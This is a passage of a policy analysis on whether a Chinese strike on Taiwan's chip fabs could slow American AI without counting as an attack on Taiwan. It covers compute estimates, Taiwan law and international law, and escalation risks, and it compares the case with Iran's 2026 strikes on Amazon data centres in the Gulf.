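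These figures cover much more than missing chips. Bloomberg's war scenario also includes a collapse in trade between China and the United States, ships avoiding the region and falling stock markets. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, described by The Columbian, assumed that makers of smartphones and other advanced electronics would have to cut production by 60 percent in a blockade and by 85 percent in a war, when South Korean chips would also be hard to get. The result depends on how long inventories last and how much other fabs can produce.

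Estimates of the damage from a blockade of Taiwan vary widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the first-year cost at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 percent of world output, with Chinese output falling by about 7 percent. A 2022 report commissioned by the American chip industry gave much higher figures. According to Finviz, citing the New York Times, it estimated that a blockade could cut Chinese output by 16 percent and American output by 11 percent. The industry was seeking government money for American fabs at the time, so it had an interest in a high figure.

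China would probably lose less than in Bloomberg's war if the fighting stopped after one strike and other trade continued, but Beijing could not count on that. Rhodium Group expects that banks would cut lending for trade with China before any government imposed sanctions, as soon as they feared that one might. This could disrupt more than $270 billion of trade.

General economic models may also understate the American loss. American companies have invested far more in AI than Chinese ones, and most of the $1 trillion a year going into data centres would have little purpose without new chips. A sharp fall in AI companies' share prices would also hurt households and pension funds well outside the industry. China would still have many more factories short of parts.

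Both governments would also find the loss hard to manage. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and people from chip-using industries looked for responses to such a disruption and found no good short-term options. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand the loss would have the advantage. On present evidence, the American economy as a whole would probably withstand it better than China's, even though American AI has more to lose.

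### Six months or several years

Suppose a strike stopped all chip shipments from Taiwan for six months. If the fabs then resumed at the output they had planned for that date, the world would have 70 percent of its planned compute a year after the strike and 88 percent after two years. If they resumed at their old level and grew from there, the industry would stay six months behind schedule, and the world would have about 62 percent of its planned compute at both dates.

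China would gain very little ground in those six months. The United States has about 72% of the world's installed compute and China has about 10%. Huawei's entire 2026 output equals a little under 2% of that installed compute, so six months of production would add about 1%, and China would lose its Nvidia imports for the same period. American labs would be delayed by several months at most, while China would have risked a war and damaged its own electronics industry. A short interruption would make sense for Beijing only if a few months could change the outcome of the AI race.

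A loss of several years could matter much more. After three years without Taiwanese chips or any replacement for them, the American stock would be about 78, allowing for chips awaiting installation and for failures. China might have 14 to 17 if Huawei kept producing at roughly its present rate or slightly below. The American advantage would shrink from about sevenfold to about fivefold. Without the strike, it would probably grow far larger, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 alone, almost twice the compute installed worldwide today. Destroying the fabs would keep China from falling much further behind but would not put it ahead by 2030.

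If the American stock of AI chips stopped growing, China could overtake it in the early 2030s, provided it learned to make fast memory at scale. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to about a third of today's world stock. But that case does not account for a war. After an attack on Taiwan, the United States and its allies would very likely cut off the remaining sales of chipmaking machines, parts and repairs to China, and Chinese chipmakers would struggle to expand that fast.

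American supply would grow too. In 2028, fabs outside Taiwan would need to make only about 1 percent of Nvidia's planned output to match what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. If they made about 7 percent and the United States got all the chips, it could keep its present lead of seven to one. TSMC's second Arizona fab should be running by then, so 7 percent looks achievable if packaging plants open in time and the Arizona fabs can get the chemicals, parts and engineers they now get from Taiwan.

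## Whether a strike in Taiwan can be anything but an attack on Taiwan

China's gain from a strike would depend on how the United States, Taiwan and their partners responded, and they would first have to decide what kind of act it was. They could judge it by China's motive, where the missile landed, whom and what it harmed, and how the victims reacted. A Chinese spokesman who called the strike sabotage of American AI would be relying on motive alone. By the other criteria it would look like an attack on Taiwan, because the missile would have hit Tainan, most of the dead would be Taiwanese, and Taipei would be asking for help.

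Motive is also the hardest of these for outsiders to check. Satellites could photograph the burned fab within hours, and hospitals would soon count the wounded. But Washington could judge why Beijing launched the strike only from what Beijing said and what Chinese forces did next.

### An internal affair with an American victim

Beijing can already explain any use of force against Taiwan without reference to AI. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) makes reunification "China's internal affair", in which outsiders may not interfere. Article 8 authorises force if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident occurs that would lead to secession, or if no hope of peaceful reunification remains. The government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may act first and report to the legislature afterwards.

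A rival's progress in AI is not among these grounds. Chinese leaders could stretch the one about reunification, since they alone decide when peaceful reunification has become impossible, but they would then be justifying a missile strike by Taiwan's political status. Article 9 would also embarrass them, because it commits the state to "exert its utmost" to protect the lives and property of Taiwanese civilians and of foreigners on the island. Engineers from Dutch, Japanese and American equipment makers work in the fabs alongside TSMC's staff.

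China would also contradict itself by calling a missile strike on a Taiwanese factory both an internal matter and sabotage of American AI. If Taiwan is part of China, the missile hit a Chinese factory and killed Chinese citizens, and no foreign country is a victim. But sabotage of American AI has a foreign victim, the United States, so China would be announcing an attack on the interests of a nuclear power. Beijing calls Taiwan an internal matter to keep Washington out, and it could hardly do that while telling Washington that the United States was the target.

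Governments can stop factories on their own soil from supplying a rival, as Washington does with export controls, and Beijing could claim that a strike on factories in Tainan was enforcing a similar ban. The claim is consistent, but it would persuade only people who already accept Chinese rule over Taiwan. Everyone else would see China using missiles to exercise authority over an island it doesn't govern, which is close to what attacking Taiwan means.

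It is unclear whether any Chinese official or scholar has publicly described the fabs as a legitimate target because they supply American AI. The 2005 law does not give that reason, and a legal commentary published in March 2026 by China Daily, a state newspaper, bases its argument on Taiwan's lack of statehood. Beijing would be more likely to persuade others that a strike was sabotage of American AI rather than an attack on Taiwan if it made the case years in advance, because a justification first given at the time of the strike would look like an excuse. But making the case early would also warn TSMC and its customers.

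### What Taipei and Washington would call it

Taiwan's government would almost certainly call the strike an armed attack. Sacks notes in *Paint it black* that Taiwan has promised not to fire the first shot, for fear of looking like the aggressor. A missile strike on Tainan would release it from that promise. The government would also have good reason to reject any claim that the target was American AI rather than Taiwan, because accepting it would mean conceding that China may fight its quarrels with America on Taiwanese soil.

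The American position is harder to predict. Officials would start from the Taiwan Relations Act, which, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), contains two passages that support different conclusions. Under one, the United States regards "any effort to determine the future of Taiwan by other than peaceful means" as a grave concern, so whether a strike qualifies depends on the attacker's purpose. A White House that wanted a reason not to invoke the act could say that China was trying to slow American data centres, not to determine the island's future. NPI (2025), a Tokyo research institute, points out that neither the act nor the other documents behind American policy define "peaceful means".

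The other passage commits the United States to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion that would jeopardise "the security, or the social or economic system, of the people on Taiwan". This commitment depends on the harm, whatever China's motive, and destroying the island's main fabs would clearly damage its economic system. The president must tell Congress promptly about any such threat, and together they decide on "appropriate action", which need not be military.

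Congress has since added one provision that doesn't cover a missile strike alone and another that probably does. In 2021 it made resisting a fait accompli a capacity that the United States must maintain as a matter of policy. It defined a fait accompli as China's use of force "to invade and seize control of Taiwan" before the United States can respond, which excludes a strike without a landing. A 2024 law requires officials to plan sanctions with European governments in case China takes "significant action against Taiwan". Its examples include a blockade and a cyberattack that threatens civilian infrastructure. The list is not exhaustive, and if a cyberattack on a fab counts, a missile strike on one should too.

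Beijing might also draw conclusions from recent diplomacy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described American policy towards Taiwan as in flux after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026) reported that the two did not discuss Taiwan in detail when Xi visited the White House in September. In Shenzhen in November, Xi warned Trump to do "the right thing" on Taiwan or risk "great turbulence" (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026).

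According to Xinhua's account of the same meeting, cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Earlier presidents used the same phrase, and it leaves open what America would do if China attacked. Chinese leaders could still conclude that Trump would welcome a reason to stay out of a war.

### When force against Taiwan counts as an armed attack

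International lawyers treat the decision to use force separately from the choice of targets once fighting has begun. The United Nations Charter governs the decision to use force. It bans attacks on the territory or political independence of "any state", and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules protect Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state.

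China argues that it may use force in Taiwan because Taiwan is not a state, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Talking Points*. Some Western commentary agrees. The Jeff Bleich Centre, at Flinders University in Australia, considers a Chinese attack probably lawful, because the ban on force applies only between states and Taiwan's democracy has no bearing on it. The China Daily commentary adds that if Taiwan is not a state, no country, including America, may lawfully come to its aid, because other countries may join in self-defence only when a victim state asks for help.

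Lawyers on the other side give more weight to who actually governs the island. GIDS (2023), a German defence research institute, argues that more than seventy years of effective control have made Taiwan a "stabilised de facto regime". According to IFHV, a German institute for the law of armed conflict, the ban on force both protects and binds such regimes. The Lowy Institute in Sydney argues that even people who see no legal border in the Taiwan Strait should accept that there is a frontier where the use of force is concerned. The Council on Foreign Relations says that an attack across the strait would threaten international peace, and that Taiwan's lack of recognition would not make the attack any less illegal.

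The International Court of Justice found that Bosnia had rights against Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention even before Yugoslavia recognised it. *Taiwan Statehood (or not) and its Ramification for Armed Conflict* (Dutton et al., 2024) reasons from this ruling that a contested state can arguably also defend itself and ask others for help. Taiwan's request could take any form, public or private, and would not need to name a particular country.

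During the Vietnam War, a senior Japanese Foreign Ministry official told parliament that crossing an internationally established line through a divided country was an armed attack. RIPS (2026), a Tokyo security institute, recounts this precedent but doubts how far it helps Taiwan, because the principle developed from cases of divided countries whose halves both came to meet the criteria for statehood.

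On balance, the argument that the UN Charter's ban on force protects Taiwan looks stronger. A European Union inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia applied the ban to Georgia's attack on South Ossetia, which almost no country recognised as a state. If the ban did not cover Taiwan, China could also bombard 23 million people without breaking the Charter's central rule, and few governments would want to defend that.

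Justifying a strike as sabotage of a rival's AI would weaken Beijing's legal case further. The argument about statehood helps, if at all, only when China claims to be using force at home. If China says it struck to weaken the United States, it needs a claim of self-defence against the United States, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) about the war on Iran notes that even pre-emptive self-defence requires a demonstrably imminent threat, which a preventive attack lacks.

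China Daily's commentary supports the same conclusion. It cites the court's ruling against Uganda over its intervention in Congo to argue that "anticipatory threat assessments" cannot replace an actual armed attack as grounds for self-defense. The commentary was meant as a warning to Washington, but its argument applies equally to a Chinese missile fired out of fear of a future American lead.

China's motive also does little to determine whom it would be fighting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began armed conflicts with those countries, even though some of the targets belonged to an American company. Taiwan's disputed status complicates the comparison. According to Emily Crawford, a law professor writing in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Indo-Pacific Volume*, the prevailing view is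 that a war between China and Taiwan would at first count as non-international. American intervention would add a separate, international war. Captured Taiwanese soldiers would lose important protections in a non-international war, but the rules on which buildings an attacker may hit are largely the same in both kinds of war.

### When a fab is a military target

Under those rules, a building is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage". Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that both must be true at the time of the attack, and that economic or political advantage does not count. The attacker must also judge each building separately, so China could not lawfully declare Taiwan's chip industry a target and attack every fab on that basis.

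Advanced fabs sell mostly to civilian buyers, but that alone would not protect them. If a factory regularly supplies an enemy's forces, the size of its civilian business does not affect whether it counts as a military objective, and most lawyers treat the whole building as one. The strength of the military link matters more. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, and President Zelensky said that they supplied parts for drones. Just Security reasons that a regular flow of parts to military users would make such a warehouse a target, but that stocking off-the-shelf electronics the army might buy one day would not.

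Most AI chips resemble electronics that no army has bought yet. While a GPU is still being made in Tainan, it may not be clear which data centre will get it, and the data centre's owner may rent it to a bank one week and a government agency the next. Some of these chips certainly end up in military use. The Intercept (2026) reports that scholars of the law of war regard the cloud as a legal target when a military relies on it. But a fab is several steps further removed from the fighting than a data centre.

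According to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon attacks, a cloud company's contract with an army does not make its data centres lawful targets, because the particular building has to serve the army. A data centre also doesn't qualify just because it once trained a military model that now runs elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a fab would not become a lawful target just because chips it made last year now help American officers plan strikes. Under the prevailing rule, an attacker in serious doubt about a building's use must treat it as civilian.

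One of TSMC's older fabs might be easier to justify legally as a target than the fabs that matter most for AI. American weapons contain programmable chips that TSMC makes, mostly on older processes, and a production line with steady military orders comes much closer to meeting the legal test for a target. But destroying that line would do little to slow American AI.

Beijing's two labels for the strike, an internal matter and sabotage, also cause problems here. The military action that a target supports must be that of a party to the conflict. If the strike is an internal matter, China's only enemy is Taiwan's armed forces, which gain nothing from GPUs bound for Texas. If Beijing points to American military AI instead, its argument works only if China is already at war with the United States, which Beijing would presumably be hoping to avoid by calling the strike sabotage.

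American doctrine could give China another argument. The Pentagon's law of war manual allows attacks on objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort, and the usual example is oil whose export pays for it. Most governments and scholars reject this because it would make nearly every business in a country at war a lawful target. China could reply that chip exports pay for Taiwan's defence. That is probably a better legal argument than anything about AI, but it would justify the strike as a blow to Taiwan's ability to fight, so there would be no point in presenting it as a strike on AI.

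Attacking a legitimate target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers can often reduce the harm by striking at night, but fabs run around the clock. Fabs also hold toxic and flammable gases. The attacker must also consider foreseeable knock-on harm, such as power cuts at a nearby hospital. Lawyers have not settled how far that duty extends. It probably wouldn't cover every shortage that followed the loss of a fab, but an attacker could not ignore the fab's many civilian customers.

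### Could the label keep a war from spreading?

The best argument for calling a strike something other than an attack on Taiwan is political, because even an unconvincing explanation can help a government that would rather not fight. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had used a faulty map. Many Chinese people never believed this, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but Beijing did not respond with force. The American explanation gave both governments a basis for settling the dispute.

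An attacker can also limit a strike in ways that others can see. In June 2025 Iran answered American attacks on its nuclear sites by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran gave warning, nobody died, and President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice. A ceasefire followed within about a day.

China could try something similar in Tainan. It might tell workers to leave one fab, fire a few missiles at it, keep its landing ships in port and name the American project it wanted to stop. A US president who already thought Taiwan's chips were not worth a war could then say that China had not invaded and that the Taiwan Relations Act allowed him to respond with sanctions. Strategic ambiguity would make this easier, since he would have no clear promise to break. The label might therefore make a small difference, by helping a reluctant president justify a decision he already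 preferred.

A strike small enough to be reassuring would achieve little. The attack on Al Udeid did little damage, which made it easier for Washington not to retaliate. But a strike on a fab makes sense only if it does lasting damage, and TSMC would still have other fabs if it lost one. To slow American AI for years, China would need to hit fabs and packaging plants from Hsinchu to Kaohsiung, along most of Taiwan's west coast, and perhaps the air defences protecting them. Few people in Taipei or Washington would see strikes on that scale as a message to an AI laboratory in California rather than an attack on Taiwan.

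Deaths would make it harder for Taiwan and the United States to show restraint. An evacuation warning could save many workers, but it would also give Taiwan's air defences time to prepare, so Chinese commanders would have reason to keep it short or give none. If several hundred engineers died, perhaps including Americans, Congress would press the US president hard to respond. Any Taiwanese leader who accepted that the strike was aimed at another country's AI would probably soon lose office.

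An invasion or a blockade could also begin with missiles. Stares and Sacks note in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that China already has in position many of the missiles, aircraft and air defences it would need for either. Its forces exercise around the island so often that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, has warned that a drill could hide preparations for an attack. If a strike came at noon in Taipei, it would also be around midnight for officials in Washington.

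The most dangerous step might come before Washington had decided whether to intervene. Chinese missiles can reach American bases in the region, so commanders would probably disperse ships and aircraft at the first sign of danger. Stares and Sacks expect Chinese planners to read such precautions as preparation for intervention. China might then attack the bases first. A strike on a factory could lead to war between China and the United States within days, even if its aim was limited and the president had been inclined to accept that it was.

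Beijing would also have difficulty proving that its aims were limited, because a government starting an invasion would have every reason to claim the same. Suppose American officials thought there was a 30 percent chance that the strike was the start of a war for the island. China would certainly call a limited strike limited, and might say the same of the start of a war 90 percent of the time. Hearing the claim should therefore lower the officials' estimate only to about 28 percent.

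They would learn more from the absence of a landing fleet. If they would see no fleet gathering after 95 percent of limited strikes but after only 20 percent of those that opened an invasion, their estimate of the chance of invasion should fall to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is realistic, because China could lie about its intentions much more easily than it could hide an army large enough to take Taiwan. Even so, the fleet could still sail a month later, and China could begin a blockade without landing anyone.

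### A message through the AI incident channel

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Beijing could in principle use the channel to say that a strike was over, what it had been meant to stop, and what would prevent another. Washington would at least know that the message was genuine, which has some value because Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could make large-scale deception easier during a crisis, including deception by third parties.

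But sending the message through an AI channel would not make it more believable. Taipei has no part in the arrangement, so the message would also reach only one of the two governments that had to decide how to respond. Nothing public suggests that either side designed the channel for missile strikes, and Taiwan hardly came up at the summit that produced it. American officials would probably answer through military and diplomatic lines instead, partly to avoid treating an attack on Taiwan as an AI incident.

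The channel could be more useful before a strike. If Chinese officials feared a particular American project, they could name it and ask for reassurance. The two governments might then agree on a response that didn't involve Taiwan, such as an inspection or a pause. But if China threatened the fabs, Washington could treat the threat itself as a challenge over Taiwan, because the Taiwan Relations Act covers "other forms of coercion" as well as force. TSMC's customers would also start to stockpile chips.

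### Likely retaliation

The first American response would probably be economic pressure and military reinforcement. The measures Sacks sets out for answering Chinese harassment of Taiwan short of armed conflict include sanctions, tighter export controls, more deployments of the Typhon missile system and more exercises in Japan's southwestern islands. A missile strike would be far more serious than such harassment, so Washington would probably do at least this much.

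Sacks describes an American strategy of denial, which means convincing China that it could not take Taiwan without unacceptable losses. The strategy relies on weapons such as anti-ship missiles and drones, which could sink an invasion fleet but would do little against missiles launched at a factory from deep inside China. After such a strike, an American president could not undo the damage by force. He could punish China, for instance by attacking its missile launchers or its own chip factories, or he could defend what was left and accept the loss. Attacks on the mainland would risk nuclear war, so he would be more likely to accept the loss after a single strike. Repeated strikes or heavy casualties could change that quickly.

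A claim of limited aims might have the most effect in Japan. The United States needs Japan's approval to use bases there for a war that is not in Japan's defence, and Stares and Sacks think America could hardly respond to an attack on Taiwan without those bases. Prime Minister Takaichi has said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", which would allow Japan to help. If China insisted that it did not intend to take the island and hinted that Japanese citizens in China might not be safe, people in Tokyo who oppose involvement would have a stronger case for delay. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, doubts that any American ally has both the will and the means to make a real difference anyway.

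Taiwan could also act without waiting for other countries. It has cruise missiles that can reach the mainland, and its government would be under enormous pressure to use them. A right of self-defence would cover stopping further strikes more clearly than retaliating for one that was over, and Taipei could reasonably expect more missiles after the first. If it fired at a launch site or a Chinese port, Beijing would have to respond to an attack on the mainland, and what it had first said about American AI would have little effect on how it responded.

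## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf

Governments have already had to respond to one attack on American computing sites abroad. In March 2026 Iran hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing power to businesses and governments. Iran said the sites supported the American military, so the two host countries had to decide whether Iran had attacked them or an American company.

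### The damage and the outage

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded the same day by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. Accounts differ on whether Iran targeted the third. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Iranian news agency Fars said it did. Amazon said only that a drone had struck nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike.

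In its first statement, quoted by 404 Media, Amazon said that "objects" had hit a data centre and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power. A day later, on 2 March, it confirmed that the objects were drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. It described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones" up to 100 kilometres apart, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). If one data centre fails, others nearby can usually take over its work. The drones badly affected two of the three UAE zones, which left too little spare capacity. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports that 25 AWS services were interrupted and 34 more were impaired. People across the region had trouble with banking, payments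 and delivery apps. But the disruption stayed local, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other AWS regions.

On 3 March Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. On 1 April Iran struck an AWS site in Bahrain, where the interior ministry confirmed a fire and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that on 15 September Amazon announced it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the Bahrain region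 will probably be offline for at least nine months.

Iran claimed further strikes on Amazon's Bahrain site in July, after fighting with the United States resumed. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported one of these claims, to which neither Amazon nor Bahrain had responded at the time. Amazon's Bahrain region had been down since April, so even a successful strike would have made little difference to customers.

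### What Iran said it was attacking

Iran's explanations for the strikes changed over time. In March, Iranian media said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). In April, the Guards described the Bahrain strike as retaliation for assassinations of Iranians (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). By July, Iran was citing an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

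None of these reasons had to do with the race to build more capable AI. An open attack on data centres is one of the methods on MAIM's sabotage ladder, but Iran used it to fight a war rather than to stop an American AI project. Nothing public suggests that any American lab was training a frontier model at these sites.

It is unclear whether the American military used the data centres that Iran struck. Amazon is one of four companies with a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, during the war. But the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on American bases, and Just Security knew of no exemption for the Gulf. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the military used the data centres.

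RUSI therefore suggests other motives. The strikes hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and they disrupted ordinary life. Iran may also have hoped to hinder American forces, or to learn from what stopped working. In an article republished by Georgia Tech, a doctoral researcher offers a simpler explanation, that data centres are large, fragile and lack their own air defences. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only about four hit data centres. If Iran aimed to frighten investors or punish the UAE for its American ties, the host country was itself a target, whoever owned the buildings.

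### How the hosts and Washington responded

Before the data centre strikes, Iran distinguished between its neighbours and the American assets on their territory, much as China would need to do in Taiwan. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* reports that Iran's delegate told the Security Council on 28 February that Iran would respect its neighbours' sovereignty and attack only American bases and assets outside the host governments' control. Bahrain's delegate, speaking for the Gulf states at the same meeting, rejected any attempt to justify the attacks.

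The UAE was just as firm. On 2 March it summoned Iran's ambassador, called the attacks a blatant violation of its sovereignty and refused to accept any excuse for them (Iran Watch, *UAE Summons Iranian Ambassador and Delivers Note of Protest*, 2026). It also pointed out that it had said it would not let anyone use its territory against Iran. On 8 March it declared itself "in a state of defense" but said it did not want to be drawn into a conflict (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

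In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Condemning Iran's Missile and Drone Attacks in the Region* (2026), the United States joined the UAE, Bahrain and four other Arab governments in saying that Iran had targeted "sovereign territory" and countries not taking part in the fighting. The statement doesn't mention Amazon, the American company that owned the damaged buildings.

On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026), which condemns Iran's attacks "against the territories" of seven states, including the UAE and Bahrain. The resolution calls them armed attacks and affirms the right of self-defence. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). The UAE put the number of co-sponsors at 135.

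So the UAE, Bahrain and the United States all treated a strike on an American target as also an attack on the host state. They could do this without denying that Iran was aiming at Americans, because one strike can be both. A UN press summary from July, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge*, for example, describes Iran as having attacked American army bases in the Gulf and the Council as having condemned attacks on Gulf states.

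Iran eventually dropped the distinction too. After a ceasefire in April, its UN ambassador said that countries whose bases, land or airspace the Americans had used were participants in the aggression, according to Rudaw's *Iran responds to Gulf states letter to UN*. Rudaw also reported that Iran demanded reparations from them.

These reactions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the governments were responding to a huge bombardment. By 8 March the UAE had counted more than 1,400 missiles and drones and complained of attacks on homes, airports and ports. It might have reacted more mildly if Iran had hit only two data centres. Iran's 2025 strike on the Al Udeid air base in Qatar is a better test of a limited attack. Qatar condemned even that as a violation of its sovereignty but did not retaliate.

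### Commercial data centres as targets

Iran's first explanation for the strikes was legally weak. Just Security points out that an attacker must establish what a site is used for before attacking it, so bombing a data centre to find out is not allowed.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian servers when striking a data centre that armed forces also use. Under the American and Israeli view it need not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it must. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further and argue that a missile strike on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if armed forces use it, because the missile can't distinguish their servers from a hospital's. They consider Iran's attacks likely war crimes. Of these views, the American one would therefore leave American cloud companies most exposed.

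Most military analysts expect more such attacks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Financial Times that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the servers. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that these strikes could spread a conflict to more countries. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

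American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut. Moffet and Travers describe strikes on 5 March as a response to the attacks on Amazon. If so, Iran's attack on American computing brought retaliation in kind within four days. However, the United States and Israel were already bombing thousands of sites in Iran and might have hit the data centres anyway. China has far more computing sites to lose than Iran, as well as its own fabs.

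### How far the comparison with Taiwan goes

Iran's strikes in the Gulf hit part of America's AI infrastructure on territory that the United States does not govern, and a strike on a Taiwanese fab would do the same. But China would find it harder than Iran did to present the target as American, because Amazon owned the Gulf data centres, whereas TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns the fabs. Iran also made no claim to the UAE or Bahrain, so it could promise to respect their sovereignty without contradicting itself. China could not do so with Taiwan, because it denies that Taiwan is sovereign. Taiwan is very unlikely to accept a distinction between an attack on American infrastructure and an attack on itself, given that the UAE and Bahrain would not accept that distinction from Iran.

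It is much harder to infer how Washington would react. The United States was already at war with Iran when the drones hit Amazon, so calling the strikes an attack on the Gulf states added little to its commitments. Calling a strike on Taiwan's plants an attack on Taiwan could help bring on a war with a nuclear power. The Gulf case also can't show whether a peacetime attack on American computing abroad would start a war.

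Taiwan would also find it harder to get formal international support. Bahrain had a seat on the Security Council and led the drafting of the resolution against Iran. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and China could veto any resolution condemning the strike. Friendly governments could issue a joint statement, but it would probably have far fewer than 135 signatories.

A strike on the fabs would do much more harm to American AI than the strikes on Amazon's data centres. Amazon's customers could restart their work elsewhere because AWS runs similar machines and software in all its 39 regions. In the quarter after the first strikes, AWS took in $42.2 billion, which Haranas describes as a record annual pace. But TSMC has no spare fabs that could take over the work of its Tainan plants. Washington could treat the loss of two cloud regions as a small part of a larger war, but losing most of its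 supply of new AI chips would put it under much more pressure to respond.

The slow recovery in the Gulf suggests that the threat of further strikes can delay repairs in wartime. Amazon planned $220 billion of capital investment in 2026, yet more than six months after the first strikes it had not fully restored either region. Iran had hit Bahrain again a month after the first attack, so Amazon had reason to wait before replacing equipment. TSMC would probably wait too, but Amazon's delay is a poor guide to how long TSMC would need. Amazon had less reason to hurry because it could earn money from its other regions, but a fab is much harder to rebuild than a data centre.

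## Hacking, insiders, power cuts and blockade

China could also interrupt Taiwan's production by hacking a fab, recruiting someone who works in one, cutting off electricity or fuel, or controlling what ships and aircraft carry off the island. Each would carry less risk of war than a missile strike, but Beijing would gain little unless deliveries stopped for years.

The act would also have to pass as something other than an attack on Taiwan. Taipei might mistake it for an accident or an ordinary crime, or Taipei and Washington might know that China was responsible but accept that the target was American AI. A hidden act can delay American AI, but it can't convey the threat that MAIM depends on, because nobody will slow an AI project over a breakdown they don't know China caused.

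### Hacking a fab

The best evidence of what malicious software can do to TSMC's output is an accidental virus infection in August 2018. On the evening of 3 August, staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and a virus spread through the company's network once they connected the machine. TSMC (2018) reported that about 80 percent of the affected machines had recovered by the afternoon of 5 August. The rest were working by the next day.

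TSMC expected the virus to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3 percent, or a little under three days of sales, and planned to make the delayed deliveries the next quarter. In its annual report, it put the final loss at NT$2.6 billion, about $85 million. Even if TSMC never made up the lost output, an attacker would need more than 60 such outbreaks to wipe out six months of production.

A deliberate attack could do more damage than the 2018 outbreak. That virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected computers around the world the year before, and it was not designed for chip factories. Stuxnet, a worm designed to attack Iran's centrifuges, broke many of them. If hackers managed to break a fab's machines, the fab might be out of use for months while TSMC waited for new ones. There is no public case of anyone doing this to an advanced fab, but the 2018 outbreak doesn't show that it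 is impossible.

Reported Chinese intrusions into Taiwan's chip industry have mostly been attempts to steal secrets. *Phish and Chips*, by the American security company Proofpoint, describes how three Chinese state-sponsored groups sent deceptive emails to people in and around the industry between March and June 2025. Proofpoint thought the motive was most likely espionage to help China make its own chips. Some targets were investment analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies. They may know a lot about a company's plans, but hacking their computers would not stop its machines. *Tall Tales* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, concludes that one group whose activity Proofpoint had also documented probably seeks only access to email accounts.

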